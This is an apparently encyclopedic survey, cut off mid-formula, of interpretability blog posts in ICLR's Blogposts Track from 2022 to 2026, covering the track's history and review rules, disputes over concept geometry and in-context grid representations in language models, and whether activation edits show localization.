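# Interpretability posts in the ICLR Blogposts Track, 2022–2026

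## The track and its interpretability posts

The Blogposts Track publishes blog posts as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Authors submit posts much as they would papers, and reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. ICLR hosts the accepted posts on a website and, since 2023, has given their authors space in its poster sessions. The track has run every year since 2022, when it was called the Blog Track. Most posts explain or re-examine published research, on topics from optimizers to protein folding. A minority are about interpretability, research into what a trained neural network represents and how it produces its outputs.

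### Why ICLR started it

Five researchers proposed the track and chaired its first edition: Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft, Claire Vernade of DeepMind, and David Dobre, Charlie Gauthier and Gauthier Gidel of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues described a field in both a reproducibility crisis and a reviewing crisis. Reviewing at the big conferences is competitive and noisy, which gives researchers an incentive to oversell their results, and papers come out faster than anyone can keep track of. Blog posts looked like a partial remedy, because a blogger can discuss a paper's limitations openly and in plain language. But posts earned little academic credit, and those who kept blogs going were mostly established researchers, or companies that could pay for writers and graphic designers.

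The chairs decided to have the conference endorse individual posts, so that a junior researcher could publish one without first building a readership. They hoped the posts would record the pitfalls and tricks that papers leave out, and serve as a quicker, crowd-sourced version of the "test of time" awards that conferences give to old papers. Their model was Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym under which a group of French mathematicians wrote textbooks because the existing ones were out of date.

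Distill, an online journal founded in 2016, had already published ambitious machine-learning blog posts, including much of the early work on circuits inside image networks. Bubeck and colleagues wanted a format that took less work. Distill's guidelines mentioned 100 or more hours of work on an article, and its articles mostly presented new research. The new track asked for posts about other people's work, written as plain text files with ordinary images.

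### How review works, and what it rewards

Review is double-blind, so authors remove their names from their posts and reviewers stay anonymous. In 2022, authors worked in a private copy of the track's code repository and uploaded it as a ZIP file. Many of those submissions needed rework once the organizers put them online, so the chairs changed the procedure. As ICLR's *A more open process* explains, authors now send the anonymized post to a public repository, an automatic pipeline turns it into a web page, and reviewers read that page and file their reviews on OpenReview, which ICLR also uses for papers. Reviewers could identify the author from the repository's history. ICLR asks them not to look, and argues that this is no less blind than reviewing a paper that is already online as a preprint. That argument is fair, but anonymity still depends on reviewers choosing not to look.

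The review criteria have stayed much the same. Reviewers look for clear teaching, new theoretical or practical insight, and experiments that reproduce or extend the original ones. The first chairs also planned to give higher scores to posts that reused less of the original paper's text and results.

In the first year, ICLR also let the discussed paper's authors comment on OpenReview while the reviews were coming in, in case the blogger had missed an appendix or made an argument that was easy to refute. The committee checked that each post was neither too kind nor too harsh to its paper.

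### How the rules loosened, 2022 to 2025

The 2022 call required each post to discuss a paper that ICLR had already published, preferably the year before. Post authors had to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which ruled out their own work, anything from their current institution, and anything by people they had collaborated with in the previous three years. They also had to avoid passing a value judgment on the paper, which seems to conflict with the founders' wish to see shortcomings pointed out.

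ICLR (2023) dropped the ban. Authors now only had to declare a conflict of interest, and reviewers judged whether the post was critical and objective enough. For example, that year's list includes a post about *Thinking Like Transformers* co-written by Gail Weiss, the paper's first author.

ICLR's 2024 call expanded the eligible papers to include those from other top venues, such as the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS and the computer-vision conference CVPR. It also confirmed that authors could write about their own papers if they disclosed this and did more than advertise them.

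The largest change came in 2025. In ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*, the chairs still invited posts about past work, but also new perspectives on existing concepts, discussions of issues such as reproducibility, analyses of AI's effects on society, and research ideas that had not worked when tried. ICLR's *2026* call kept the same list and the same conflict rule. The wider scope mattered a good deal for interpretability because a post no longer needed a target paper, so a literature review or new experiments on a language model could qualify.

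The track grew in the same period, though not steadily. It drew over 60 submissions in 2022 and accepted 20. The 2023 list has 11 posts. ICLR (2024) announced 22 for the third edition, and in 2025 the track accepted 48 of 96 submissions, a much higher acceptance rate than in 2022. (ICLR's 2025 conference program has 49 entries, one more than the announcement.) ICLR's 2026 program and the ICLR (2026) fact sheet both give 58 posts. The track's ICLR (2026) website had 56 in April; *Discretisation invariance* and *Generative AI Archaeology* were missing. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, about 92 for every blog post.

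### Five terms, with one example

Suppose a language model reads "The capital of France is" and predicts "Paris". Each layer produces a list of numbers, called **activations**, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 entries and can be treated as a vector *h*.

The last token, "is", carries no information about France by itself. An **attention head** is a component that copies information from some token positions to others, and here some head has to copy information about "France" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so there are 144 candidates.

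To test whether information about the country has reached "is", a researcher can collect activations at that word from many such sentences and train a **probe** on them. A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum *w·h + b* whose sign separates France from Italy. If the probe correctly classifies sentences outside its training set, the activations contain information about the country, but the model may not use it.

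**Ablation** comes closer to showing what the model uses. The researcher removes one head, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many sentences, and measures how far the probability of "Paris" falls. **Steering** changes the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. For example, the researcher can compute *v*, the average activation over sentences about Italy minus the average over sentences about France, then replace *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and check whether the model now answers "Rome".

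After a success in any of these tests, people may claim localization, meaning that particular components hold the behavior or the piece of knowledge. This claim needs a random baseline, which is the same measurement on random vectors, labels or components. With 768 numbers per sentence and only a few hundred sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on its training data, even coin tosses. And if removing ten random heads hurts the prediction as much as removing the ten chosen ones, the result is no evidence that the chosen heads matter more than others.

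### Which posts count as interpretability

The table includes posts whose main question is what a network represents or computes. The two posts about steering qualify because the effect of an edit is evidence, strong or weak, about what the activations represent. *Thinking Like Transformers* barely qualifies because it is about what the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can compute, not what a particular trained model does.

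| Year | Post | Authors | Work revisited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Representation Change in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* | Goerttler, Müller, Obermayer | Studies of which layers change when a network adapts to a new task |
| 2022 | *PPLM Revisited* | Nguyen and colleagues | Plug and Play Language Models, an early steering method |
| 2023 | *Thinking Like Transformers* | Rush, Weiss | The 2021 paper of the same name |
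| 2024 | *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* | Rossi, Yuan, Hannagan | *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* |
| 2024 | *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* | McCarter | TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of tables |
| 2025 | *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* | Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal, Schoots | Work on the geometry of categorical and hierarchical concepts |
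| 2025 | *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* | Wang, Veitch | Work that tests localization by editing activations |
| 2025 | *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* | Huang, Wang | Earlier steering with vectors for safety concepts |
| 2025 | *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?* | Xie | The theory that a classifier's outputs approximate Bayesian probabilities |
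| 2025 | *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* | Liu, Zhang, Yeung | Review of five techniques |
| 2026 | *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* | Arditi | Park and colleagues (2025), on language models that trace walks on a graph |
| 2026 | *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* | Ning, Rangaraju, Kuo | No single paper; new plots of GPT-2 and LLaMa activations |
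| 2026 | *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations* | Dangeti, Gajula, Jamwal, Srivastava | Several machine representations of artistic style |
| 2026 | *How To Open the Black Box* | Cao, Zhang, Li, Ding | Review of methods that extract features from activations |

Several posts are close to interpretability. *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* (2025) uses the neuroscientific idea of a memory's physical trace to discuss how language models store information. *The effect of feature resolution on embedding dimension* (2026) is about how far a dataset can be compressed, and *An Overview of Subliminal Learning* (2026) surveys how one model can pick up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. *Looking at the Performer from a Hopfield Point of View* (2022) matches the formula of a kind of attention that needs less compute to that of the Hopfield network, a classical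 model of memory, so it is closer to architecture theory.

Another near miss is a 2026 post on attacks against text classifiers, which differs between the conference program and the track's website. In the program, its title ends "Why Attacked Inputs Are More Stable, Not Less", and the abstract reports unusually low condition numbers for attacked inputs in the early layers. A condition number measures how unevenly a layer stretches small changes in its input, so a low number means the stretching is fairly even. On the website, the second half of the title is different, and the abstract places attacked inputs in badly conditioned regions at layer 12. The post was presumably revised after submission. The 2025 post on concept activation vectors also differs between the two. The program's abstract reports better code generation, while the version that ICLR hosts on the track's website leaves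 that out and reports a failure on short factual knowledge.

### No posts on feature attribution

No post on the 2023 to 2026 lists is mainly about feature attribution, one of the oldest and most widely used branches of interpretability. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. In the example above, it would measure how much the word "France" contributed to the output "Paris". The closest post is *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* (2024), which is about training-data attribution, a way of estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's output.

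The gap is weak evidence, because the track ran just a dozen interpretability posts in four years and nobody knows which submissions the chairs rejected. It does fit the rest of the table, where nearly every entry is about something inside the network.

### How the mix changed

The number of interpretability posts has grown because the track has grown, but their share has stayed small. By the test above, they account for 1 of 11 posts in 2023, 2 of 22 in 2024, 5 of 48 in 2025 and 4 of 58 in 2026. That is about a tenth each year until 2026, when it was about 7%, and reclassifying one or two borderline posts would erase that dip.

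The subjects of the interpretability posts changed more than their share of the track did. The posts up to 2024 mostly take a published account of how some kind of network works and explain or test it, often on small models or artificial tasks. From 2025, large pretrained models and arguments about evidence dominate. Golechha and colleagues, Wang and Veitch, and Arditi each take a result that other researchers had read as a discovery about a model's internals and offer a more ordinary explanation. The first call's advice against value judgments would have made such posts awkward to write. The two literature reviews and the collection of new activation plots by Ning and colleagues also date from after the 2025 rule change. The old rules required posts to revisit a paper, which the collection does not do.

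## What patterns in activations show

### Right angles and polytopes

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The model gives tokens with larger dot products a higher probability. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for meaning in how the unembeddings are arranged.

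"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" represents each concept as a vector, written ℓ(animal) for "animal", and makes two claims. The first is that the difference between a narrower concept and a general one is orthogonal to the general one, so ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) is orthogonal to ℓ(animal). The reason given is that pushing a model toward "animal" should not change the odds between mammals and birds. The second claim is that the members of a category are the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Four members, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form a tetrahedron, which is an example of a simplex, the simplest kind of polytope. The evidence came from Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, and LLaMA-3-8B. It used concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy, including 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs.

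The paper won first prize at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and ICLR selected it for a talk in 2025. At the same conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data gives similar results. Their abstract in ICLR's program calls the earlier paper's findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

The argument starts from a preprocessing step called whitening. Before measuring any angle, Kiho Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding and rescale the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction, which tends to push them toward right angles with each other.

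*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* has a toy example in which an invented concept hierarchy passes the orthogonality test. The vocabulary is six letters, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions, where whitening can make all six vectors orthogonal. The invented concept "blegg" covers *a*, *b* and *c*, and the narrower concept "lant" covers only *a*. With unit-length letter vectors and the original paper's scaling, the blegg vector is the average (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and the lant vector is *a*. The dot products of blegg with lant and with itself are both 1/3, so blegg is exactly orthogonal to lant − blegg. (The post writes blegg as a sum, which would give −2 instead of 0, so the argument needs the average.)

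Gemma has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√2048 = 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.044 and 0.044. Random points also form simplices. For example, four random points form a tetrahedron unless one falls exactly in the plane of the other three, which has probability zero.

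Golechha and colleagues then ran the original code on two word lists from ChatGPT. One sorted emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated words each; the first began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both lists gave plots much like those for animals. Words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the team expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. An untrained, random unembedding matrix also produced the 90-degree angles and the polytopes.

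These baselines make the original plots much weaker evidence, because a simplex that also appears for nonsense categories doesn't show that the model organizes animals in a special way. A measurement that separates animals from nonsense could still reveal such structure. The critique has few numbers, so readers have to judge by eye how similar the plots are. One commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, sampled random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but they were smaller than those for animals.

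### The original authors' reply

One of the original authors replied in the same comments, conceding that the first experiments lacked baselines. The author also corrected the emotion test by estimating a vector for joy, which the critics had never done. Its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, ten standard deviations from zero, so the two are clearly related, though the critics had expected the opposite sign.

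Kiho Park and colleagues added three controls to the paper:

- **A random parent.** They replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This is an easy test to pass. If a child and an unrelated parent are orthogonal and equally long, child minus parent has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, because the parent is still in there with a minus sign.
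- **Shuffled vectors.** They shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, which destroys meaning but keeps the word lists nested. The right angles survived, just as they do for bleggs and lants. The critics were right about this part.
- **Shuffled vectors with separate samples.** They estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's list no longer sat inside the parent's. With shuffled vectors the cosine drifted to about −0.2, nine standard deviations from zero, while with the real ones it stayed near zero.

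The third control matters most. The drift is close to what the six-letter arithmetic predicts. With orthogonal word vectors, a child concept half the size of its parent gives −0.24, and one a quarter of the size gives −0.16. The real vectors avoid the drift because the words missing from one sample resemble the words in it, a resemblance that whitening cannot create.

The paper's intervention test adds less than it seems to, because it measures the same geometry again. Adding a plant-to-animal direction to the final activation moved the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. Because the last step of the model is linear, each shift is the dot product of the added direction and a difference of word vectors, whatever the context.

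Golechha acknowledged in the comments that the new controls were much better, but still worried about steering, because when opposites are at right angles there is no obvious way to push a model from one to the other. The ICLR version of the post, dated 28 April 2025, two months after the revised paper, kept the word "trivially", and the forum copy of its text does not discuss the shuffled controls. By then the word was too strong for the hierarchy result, though it still fits the simplex plots. The post won a runner-up award in the track. A search found no public reviews of it.

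A year later, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, took a position between the two sides without citing the post. They repeated the orthogonality test on Gemma 2B with a shuffled-parent baseline, and the real parents again differed clearly from the shuffled ones. They then built artificial word vectors, assuming only that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often in text, with co-occurrence falling roughly exponentially with WordNet distance. These vectors had nearly the same right angles.

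Their proof explains why. Among the directions that separate branches in such vectors, the one with the greatest variation separates the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and those with less variation separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. The geometry is real, but word statistics are enough to produce it, without any special machinery for hierarchies in the model. The theory covers simple word vectors, not the training of a transformer, so it may not be the whole explanation. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same right angles at every layer, with an average cosine of 0.72 between child and parent. Nested word lists could produce that pattern too, so the result needs the separate-samples control.

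### A grid of words

The next dispute is about activations that change as a model reads. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues (2025; not Kiho Park's group) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a 4×4 grid that had nothing to do with their meanings. They took a random walk on the grid, moving only between horizontal or vertical neighbors, and gave the list of visited words to Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to continue the walk, and they scored it by the total probability it gave to valid neighbors.

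The researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The 16 averages gradually formed the grid when plotted along the top two directions. Rings and hexagonal lattices appeared in the same way. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly circle stayed in the top two directions and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

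Core Francisco Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to fit the graph, and that this lets it predict valid steps. They tracked the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighboring words, and found that it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They also considered whether the model was just copying neighbors it had already seen. By their formula, a perfect copier on a 25-word grid would reach 87% accuracy after 50 words. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then quickly, which rules out a copier that needs one or two examples but not one that needs many.

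They also had some causal evidence. They changed the current word's activation along the top two components to match another word's average, then checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbor of that other word. This happened in 57% of cases on the grid, compared with 16% after a random change. With three components, it happened in 68%. They described this as a partial causal role.

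### Arditi's simpler explanation

Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains both the accuracy and the picture. The proposed mechanism is the induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had studied in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It needs two types of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "bird" in "apple bird" also carries information about "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head uses that information to find "bird" and predicts it. In a random walk, whatever followed "apple" before is a neighbor of "apple", so the copied answer is always valid.

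Arditi scored all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on repeated random sequences to find those that behave most like each type, then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero. The control removed random heads from outside both top-32 lists. Accuracy is averaged over 16 walks.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | |
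| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| Random heads | about 0.85 | |

The third row is the most informative. With 32 induction heads removed, the model still has its grid but does badly, so the grid alone is not enough for the task. The fifth row doesn't show whether the grid helps, because removing previous-token heads breaks both the copying and the geometry.

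Arditi proposed that the grid could come from "neighbor mixing" rather than being something the model builds for a purpose. Previous-token heads add some of the preceding word's representation to each word's, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many visits, the activation for "apple" becomes "apple" plus a blend of its neighbors. To test this, Arditi drew 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each. Their PCA plot was a shapeless cloud, but it showed a clear 4×4 grid after Arditi added the mean of the neighbors' vectors to each vector once.

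A smaller case, which is an illustration and not the post's experiment, shows why this works. Put eight tokens on a ring, give each a random vector, and replace each vector with the average of itself and the mean of its two neighbors. Any set of values around the ring is a sum of waves. A wave that goes around once changes little from one token to the next, so averaging hardly affects it. A wave that flips sign at every token cancels completely. If every wave starts with a variance of 1, the expected variances afterwards are:

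| Waves around the ring | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 |

The one-wave pattern has two versions, a sine and a cosine, which become the top two principal components and form a circle when plotted against each other. Before averaging, these top two components would hold about 2/7 (29%) of the expected variance, and afterwards they hold 73%. The random vectors contained no ring, so the circle comes entirely from the averaging. Averaging also brings neighbors closer together relative to the other tokens, so a fall in Dirichlet energy fits both Arditi's account and the original one.

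Individual activations in Llama also fit the idea. When "math" follows "plane", the activation for "math" tends to lie between the averages for the two words. But Arditi lists some gaps in the explanation. An attention head transforms what it copies, while the toy model adds it unchanged. Previous-token heads also work from the first words onward, but the grid becomes clear only late in the sequence.

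### How much the ablations support

The post's abstract in ICLR's program says that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, while the one on the track's website says only that they can solve the task. The website's description is better, because after the strongest ablations the model still scored 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.19 if it spread its probability evenly over the 16 words. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 may account for the difference, but so may something else. The ablations show that these heads matter far more than random ones, but not that the geometry is useless.

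jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested that directly. This replication removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid from Llama's activations, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid subspace as well took it to 20%, close to chance. jackransome concluded that the geometry is part of how the heads do their work.

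That conclusion may be right, but the random baseline is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 hold almost none of the variance, whereas the grid directions are those along which the 16 words differ most. Deleting them probably removes some information about which word the model is processing, which a copying circuit also needs. A fairer control would remove three other directions that hold as much variance. The intervention by Core Francisco Park and colleagues also fails to separate the grid from word identity, since making "apple" resemble "bird" could simply make the induction heads look up "bird". Another result in the replication favors neighbor mixing. When jackransome kept the words but moved them around the grid, the subspace changed almost completely, as expected if each word's position comes from its neighbors.

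In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) cite both Arditi and jackransome and argue that two mechanisms run in parallel. They mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both layouts in the activations at once, in orthogonal subspaces. Transplanting late-layer activations from one run to another transferred the preference for a graph almost completely. Steering along the difference between the graphs also worked, while controls with matched length or shuffled labels failed. These are better controls than a random subspace. The results show that the activations hold usable information about which graph applies, though not necessarily a map that the model uses.

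Other work tests whether a model can use the map for anything besides predicting the next step. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori and colleagues reproduced the geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, but the models struggled to use it once instructions separated the walk from the question. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples help. The models put a larger share of their attention on the random walk with 16 examples in the prompt than with none, especially in the middle and later layers. So the geometry may be a byproduct in the original task, yet models may still be able to learn to use it when copying is not enough. A search found no public reviews of Arditi's post, no award and no reply from the original authors.

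### Two posts about plotting

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo's *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) applies PCA and UMAP, a nonlinear plotting method, to activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa. Its main finding is that the outputs of attention layers and of the feed-forward layers between them form separate clusters through the middle of the network. This is a useful description, but any two sets of vectors whose averages differ enough will separate in such a plot, so the clusters alone are little evidence of what the layers compute.

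*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (2025) is a tutorial that uses PCA and hidden Markov models, which divide a sequence into a few recurring states, to find phases of training that may not be visible in the loss curve. The natural random baseline is a random walk. For a long walk in many dimensions, PCA puts about 61% of the variance on the first component and 15% on the second, and the path traces a smooth U. A smooth curve through training is therefore weak evidence of distinct phases unless it differs from that U. A search found no reviews, awards or later citations for either post.

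## What editing activations shows

### From a successful edit to a location

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers often edit a component's activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. If an edit to a few attention heads makes a model more truthful, they conclude that those heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, cite 17 works that follow roughly this pattern and argue that a successful edit is little or no evidence for that kind of conclusion.

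Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 1,000 candidate locations encode the behavior. Edits succeed at 95% of these true locations and 90% of the 900 false ones, which gives 95 successes at true locations and 810 at false ones. A successful edit therefore raises the probability that a location is a true one only from 10% to about 10.5% (95/905). If edits succeeded at only 10% of the false locations, a successful edit would raise the probability to 51%. The success rate at false locations therefore matters most, and a study that edits only its chosen location does not measure it.

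Hase and colleagues raised part of this problem earlier, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing, a popular way to locate facts in a model, didn't help identify the best layer to edit. They also pointed out that a successful edit at one location doesn't show that the location was necessary, or better than others.

### Finding the best edit at a chosen location

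Wang and Veitch took their test case from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method by Li, Patel and colleagues for making language models more truthful. The model is Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and the task is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. ITI trains a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head it keeps, it computes a vector *θ* that points from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. It then adds *αθ* to the head's output at every token the model generates.

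Wang and Veitch first compared the heads ITI chooses by probing with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence for localization than it seems, because ITI uses the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to build the edit. Where the probe is poor, *θ* may be mostly noise, so the edit could fail even if the head is relevant. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location.

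To find it, they adapted a method from alignment training, which pushes a model toward preferred answers. They paired true and false answers to the same questions, 6,560 pairs for training, and applied Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For each pair, IPO minimizes

[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to an answer, y⁺ is the true answer and y⁻ the false one. (The post has "argmax" in front of its version, which must be a slip.) The first two terms measure how far the edit has raised the log-odds of the true answer over the false one, and 1/(2τ) is the target. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds should rise by a factor of about 148. With τ = 0.5, the other end of the range they tried, the factor is 2.7.

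IPO normally changes weights, but the claim under test is about activations. Wang and Veitch connected the two through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to a weight matrix. Let *o* be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector, and *W* the matrix that combines them. The simplest LoRA correction replaces *W* with *W + baᵀ*, which adds *(a·o)b* to the layer's result. The correction therefore acts as a steering vector *b* whose strength, *a·o*, depends on the input.

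But *b* is added after *W* has mixed the heads, so it doesn't belong to any particular head. They therefore replaced *b* with *Wb*, which is the sum of one term *W_h b_h* for each head *h*. Each *b_h* is a vector added to that head's output. They set *b_h* to zero for every head outside the chosen set and trained the rest.

Even when the edit changes only a single head's 128 numbers, its strength, *a·o*, still depends on all 4,096 numbers from the layer's 32 heads. An edit at an irrelevant head could therefore use information about truthfulness from the layer's other heads. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could instead be constant, which would have been a stricter test.

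### Random heads work too

To estimate the best possible result, they trained the correction without restricting which heads it could edit, which gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers. The optimized edit at ITI's 16 heads came close to this result. However, optimized edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though the same random heads had looked much worse under ITI. So the first baseline had mostly measured the quality of ITI's edits.

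Editing 16 heads at once might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch optimized edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five matched the ceiling, and none of those had high probing accuracy. At that rate, around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would match the ceiling. Because the sample is small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 410.

The post treats this as refuting the localization claim, but the other 19 heads fell short, so editing a single head is a somewhat selective test. If all true locations and 21% of false ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that a head is a true location from a prior of 10% to about 35%. That is weak evidence, but stronger than the 16-head edits provide. Because the heads were sampled at random, the results don't show how often the heads ITI selects would pass individually.

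The model might encode truthfulness in many heads. Wang and Veitch reply that monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. They don't consider a property usefully localized if a random location would do as well. They are right, at least for monitoring. ITI's heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes.

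The experiment covers one model and one behavior, and the post presents most of its results as plots. This is enough for a counterexample, but not to estimate how often edits mislead in other models or for other behaviors. An earlier version appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024. A search found no public reviews of the post and no reply from the ITI team. Two 2026 papers on localization, both discussed below, cite Hase and colleagues for the gap between localization and editing.

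### Would ablation do better?

An optimized edit is a very permissive test because training can adjust thousands of numbers until something works, and it may make a head affect the behavior even if that head had no part in it before. Ablation leaves almost nothing to adjust, and swapping activations between inputs is similarly constrained. In the earlier example, a researcher could copy one head's output from "The capital of Italy is" into the run on "The capital of France is" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome". The copied output contains only information the head already carried. By this argument, ITI's edit could distinguish between heads because it was crude.

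Wang and Veitch didn't test ablation or swapping, so their result doesn't directly apply to those methods, and some later work supports the reply. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a small set of heads can badly damage one capability. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) write in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* that these removals leave performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. The optimized edits lacked this kind of selectivity. Arditi's ablations, which compared chosen heads with random ones, are also stronger evidence than those edits.

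But ablation can also be an ambiguous guide to what a head encodes, because removing a head sometimes improves accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues searched three models of about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three heads whose removal raises accuracy. They chose the sets using one group of questions and tested them on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3's arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%, but this probably doesn't mean that the removed heads encoded poor arithmetic.

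Their toy model suggests another explanation. Two tasks share an input *U*, which the first should ignore and the second should multiply by *a*. A model trained equally on both learns to multiply *U* by *a*/2, which leaves a squared error of *a*²/4 on each. Removing the head that carries *U* cuts the first task's error to zero and raises the second's to *a*². The head has a definite job, but the change in either score alone is a poor guide to what it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that ablation measures an effect and doesn't reveal the computation behind it.

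Even a restricted, well-controlled edit to the right head can also fail to show what that head does. In *Keel* (2026), a frontier model repairs smaller vision-language models by changing their weights. One repair multiplied a single head's output weights by 1.5 and raised diagnostic accuracy by 7.81 points. Halving those weights lowered accuracy by the same amount, and an equally large boost to the neighboring head also lowered it. This is a much tighter test than an optimized edit, though the diagnostic set may have been small, since 7.81 points would be 5 questions out of 64. The repair seems to have worked by preventing repetitive loops, not by improving the model's vision.

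The post's warning holds up well for methods that rewrite facts in a model's weights, which are closer to its target. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) studied two of them, ROME and MEMIT, and found that edits to unrelated facts all worked through abnormally strong attention in later layers. Blocking this attention during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. Because edits to so many facts share this mechanism, it is weak evidence of where the model stored any one of them. The old fact may also survive the edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found later attention heads that still brought back the original answer, and zeroing them made that answer less likely and the new one more likely.

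*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that each fact is stored in a few neurons. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether updating only particular parameters makes a model forget more effectively.

### Steering toward a word list

Two other posts tested steering as a way to control text, without trying to locate anything in the model. The earlier, *PPLM Revisited* (2022), reproduced a method that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues built on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019).

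PPLM edits *H*, the stored attention data from earlier tokens that the model consults when it predicts the next one. An attribute model estimates *p(a|H)*, the probability that the text has the desired attribute *a*. Before each new token, PPLM repeats the following update, usually 3 to 10 times:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a|H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a|H + ΔH)‖^γ

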